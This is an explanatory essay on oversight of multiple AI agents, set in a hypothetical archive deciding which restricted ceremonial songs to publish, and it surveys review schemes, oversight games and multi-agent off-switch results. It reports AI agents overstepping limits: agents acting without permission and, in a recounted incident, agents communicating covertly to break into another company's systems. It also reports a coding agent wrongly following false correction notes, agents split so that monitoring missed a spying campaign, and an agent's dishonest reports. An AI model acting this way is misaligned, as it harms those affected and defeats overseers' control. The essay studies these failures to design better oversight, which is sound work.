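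A mistaken reviewer can make a good decision worse. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a test in which an agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol had to move old files to cheaper storage and leave pointers to them. Notes left for the agent falsely said it had got this wrong before and should point to a different folder if its work was unconfirmed. The agent checked both folders and correctly concluded that the other one held outdated copies, but it redirected the pointers there anyway. The same thing happened in two different programs for running coding agents.

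An archive's agents could respond in the same way to a director who wrongly remembers that a song is open. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. Building an agent that is corrigible but not submissive is an unsolved problem. For now, an archive could require its agents to report the conflicting evidence and wait, at least when acting on the correction would be irreversible.

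The most serious objection in this example is that the centre may not know about the restriction. If nobody wrote the rule down, the director's r is close to zero, and even a dozen diligent reviewers could publish the song. The Passamaquoddy's funeral ceremony, for example, was open for years at institutions that had curators.

Despite these objections, central review has one advantage. A reviewer who sees all the agents' work can notice harm that isn't visible in any one agent's work. Anderson recounts how a hacking group split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the combination. An archive could make the same kind of mistake without intending harm, by releasing songs that are harmless individually but together reveal a ceremony.

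### Other ways to catch a mistake

The table compares several arrangements for the 20 restricted songs that the classifier missed. It assumes that whoever checks a recording recognises every restriction.

| Arrangement | Recordings checked | Missed songs found before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything flagged | 670 | 0 |
| Check everything cleared | 9,330 | 20 |
| Check what only a second classifier flags, if its errors are independent | 484 | 18 |
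| The same, if both classifiers make the same errors | 0 | 0 |
| Check 300 cleared recordings at random | 300 | 0.6 on average |
| Wait for appeals after publication | 0 | 0 |

Under **community decision**, the assumption behind the table may not hold, because the people who recognise the restrictions do the checking and can often narrow the search before anyone listens to a recording. Suppose a community says that all its restricted songs come from certain ceremonies, which account for 600 of the recordings. Checking those takes 300 hours and can find all 200 restricted songs, including the 20 that the classifier missed. The archive should pay for that time, because otherwise it only shifts its costs to the community. Communities can also disagree among themselves, and they have no reason to set the archive's storage budget.

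**Escalation** means that an agent hands a decision to a reviewer instead of making it. The archive's four agents disagree about almost every option, so escalating every disagreement would send nearly everything to the director. It is better to escalate disagreements about facts. For example, if a second classifier with the same accuracy but independent errors checks the cleared recordings, it flags 18 of the 20 missed songs and about 466 harmless ones. The reviewer then checks 27 recordings for each restricted song she finds, instead of 467.

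Independent errors are hard to achieve, however. Anderson recommends running monitors on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families. That should help with mistakes that come from training, but not with a restriction that is missing from the data.

**Random audit** measures error rates well but can easily miss rare errors. A sample of 300 cleared recordings has a 52 per cent chance of containing none of the 20 restricted songs, and the archive would need to sample about 1,300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it finds none in a sample of 300, it can be 95 per cent confident that restricted songs make up less than about 1 per cent of the cleared pile, which could mean 90 songs. But if a software fault raised the restricted share to 2 per cent, a sample of 300 would almost certainly reveal it.

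An audit can also discourage dishonest reports. The access agent gains 3 points if its lie replaces D with A. If the archive checks one report in 20 and a check always detects the lie, a penalty of more than 60 points makes the lie lose points on average. Like the payments in an auction, the penalty deters only an agent that cares about it.

**Appeal** uses the knowledge of the people affected, but they have to know about the decision. The liver patient found out by accident. UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* describes how transplant programmes in the United States can request a different score when they think the calculated one misstates how urgently a patient needs a liver. A board decides on each request, so doctors can contribute what they know without each rewriting the formula. For ceremonial songs, an appeal has to come before publication, so the archive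 would need to notify the community and wait. If silence counted as consent, a community with no staff to answer letters would have its songs published without its agreement.

**Separate powers** divide control among several bodies. The archive's board could set the weights, the community could hold a veto over its recordings, and an outside auditor could inspect samples and publish the results. No single body would then have authority over everything, as a central reviewer does. Decisions would take longer, though, and some mistakes may fall outside every body's responsibilities. When the bodies conflict, somebody also has to decide whose interests come first. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats this as a governance choice that technique alone can't settle.

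Formally separate bodies may share the same outlook. The Liver Advisory Group writes the allocation policy, and a different group approves it and reviews it every year (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025). NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* also requires the advisory group to investigate errors and near-misses and publish its minutes. All of these checks took place within one organisation, and the five-year limit remained in place despite them. A community veto provides stronger separation, because the community doesn't work for the archive and is harmed by its mistakes.

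### Agents that learn when to ask

Escalation would take less effort if agents could learn which decisions need it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a human. The agent has a plan from an existing program and either acts on it or asks the human. At the same moment, the human chooses either to trust the agent or to oversee it. The human can change or stop the plan only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the plan goes ahead.

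Their main theorem gives conditions under which an agent's wish for more freedom can't hurt the human. It assumes a potential game, the kind in which one shared function tracks every player's gains from changing its own behaviour. The proof has three steps:

1. The agent's value is the potential plus a term that depends only on what the human does. If the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the potential must have risen.
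2. The human's value is the same potential plus a term that depends only on what the agent does.
3. If being asked less often doesn't lower that second term, the human's value can't have fallen.

The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe acts and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that, if any safe way of playing exists, the safe one with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce oversight on its own without giving up safety.

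The guarantee weakens quickly when interests differ. If each player's reward can depart from a shared reward by up to κ at each step, the human's loss when the agent prefers to act can be as large as

4κ ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is how much the next step counts relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99, a departure of one point per step allows a loss of up to 400 points. The archive's access agent differs from the community by much more than that on some songs, so it would need a different reward before this theorem offered much comfort.

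In the first experiment, an agent had learned a route across a grid, and the researchers then put lava in its way. The overseer knew nothing about the route and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the agent consulted the overseer near the lava and acted alone elsewhere. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and interventions occurred at 28 per cent of steps.

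The second experiment used language models on office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as placing a trade without being told the amount. The researchers built 144 scenarios, trained on 114 and tested on the other 30. The agent asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. If those rates carried over to the 10,000 recordings, the agent would ask about 199 of the 200 restricted songs and 382 of the others, which would be a far better result than the classifier's.

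The results probably wouldn't carry over to the archive. The risky steps in the experiment involved gaps in the instructions that a language model could recognise, and the simulation penalised the agent during training whenever it got one wrong. A recording with an unwritten restriction has no such visible gap, and the archive can't impose the penalty until the community tells it about the mistake. The "human" in the experiment was a second language model, trained alongside the first. It oversaw 99.8 per cent of the risky steps, which is probably more than a tired archivist would.

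*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) is closer to the archive's situation, because the agent and the human each know something that the other doesn't. The agent learns what the human knows mainly from being overruled, and the human can overrule it only after it asks. An agent that rarely asks therefore has few chances to find out that it should ask more. If the access agent stopped asking about lullabies because the community had approved the last fifty, it would not learn that a singer's family had since gone into mourning. The archive should make it ask about a few randomly chosen recordings that seem safe, and accept the small amount of extra review.

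### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

These games extend an older one, the off-switch game, in which an agent unsure of what a person wants has a reason to let that person stop it. Suppose an act is equally likely to gain 6 points or lose 4. Acting without asking is worth 1 point on average. If the agent first asks someone who always knows which outcome will follow, she allows the act when it would gain points and stops it when it would lose them, so asking is worth 3 points on average.

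The argument depends on the reviewer always being right and the agent losing no points by asking. If asking loses the agent 2.5 points, it is worth only half a point, so the agent acts alone. It also acts alone if the reviewer is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* makes the general point that small changes to such assumptions can produce an agent that resists correction.

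Adding a second agent can have the same effect. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives an example with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. An agent can launch its campaign, ask the marketing manager, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of the budget and the second 60 per cent. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 alone and the other's to lose 0.48, but is very unsure of both figures. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. The table gives the first agent's expected results.

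| First agent | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Asks | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scraps | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

When the second agent is out of the way, the first prefers asking (0.49) to launching (0.48). In the other two columns it prefers to launch, because if it asks, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to fail. The second agent reasons in the same way, so both launch without permission. They then expect −0.10 and 0.10, instead of the 0.39 and 0.40 they would have expected if both had asked.

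Neither agent is hostile to the manager, and testing either one alone would show that it defers to her. An archive that tested its agents separately could likewise discover the problem too late. Suppose the access and preservation agents both need the director's permission to use the last 100 staff hours. Each might ask her when working alone, but start the work without asking if it judged that she might give the hours to the other.

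Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the results of the agents' actions add up. Whatever the second agent does then changes the value of all the first agent's options by the same amount, so an agent that prefers to ask when alone still prefers to ask. The result holds for any number of agents, but it can fail if the results deviate even slightly from a sum. For example, if running both campaigns brought a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.40 from its own campaign would now expect 0.55 and stop asking, because that is above the 0.50 threshold for acting without review.

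The utilitarian sum does not guarantee this condition, because the archive adds up scores for different objectives, while the theorem is about adding up the results of different actions. Even if the archive calculates its totals perfectly, two songs from one ceremony can do more harm together than the sum of the harm each does alone.

The model leaves out communication between agents, which might help them agree to ask or agree not to. Simon (2026) recounts in *The Crowd in the Machine* how hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and broke into another company's systems in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

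Both games also give the agent the power to act without permission. An archive can take that power away with a software lock. The community could then give approval for its own songs, and the director could give it in disputes over staff hours. Someone with authority over the whole system still has to maintain the lock and be able to stop all four agents if one finds a way round it, but that person doesn't need to review 9,330 recordings.
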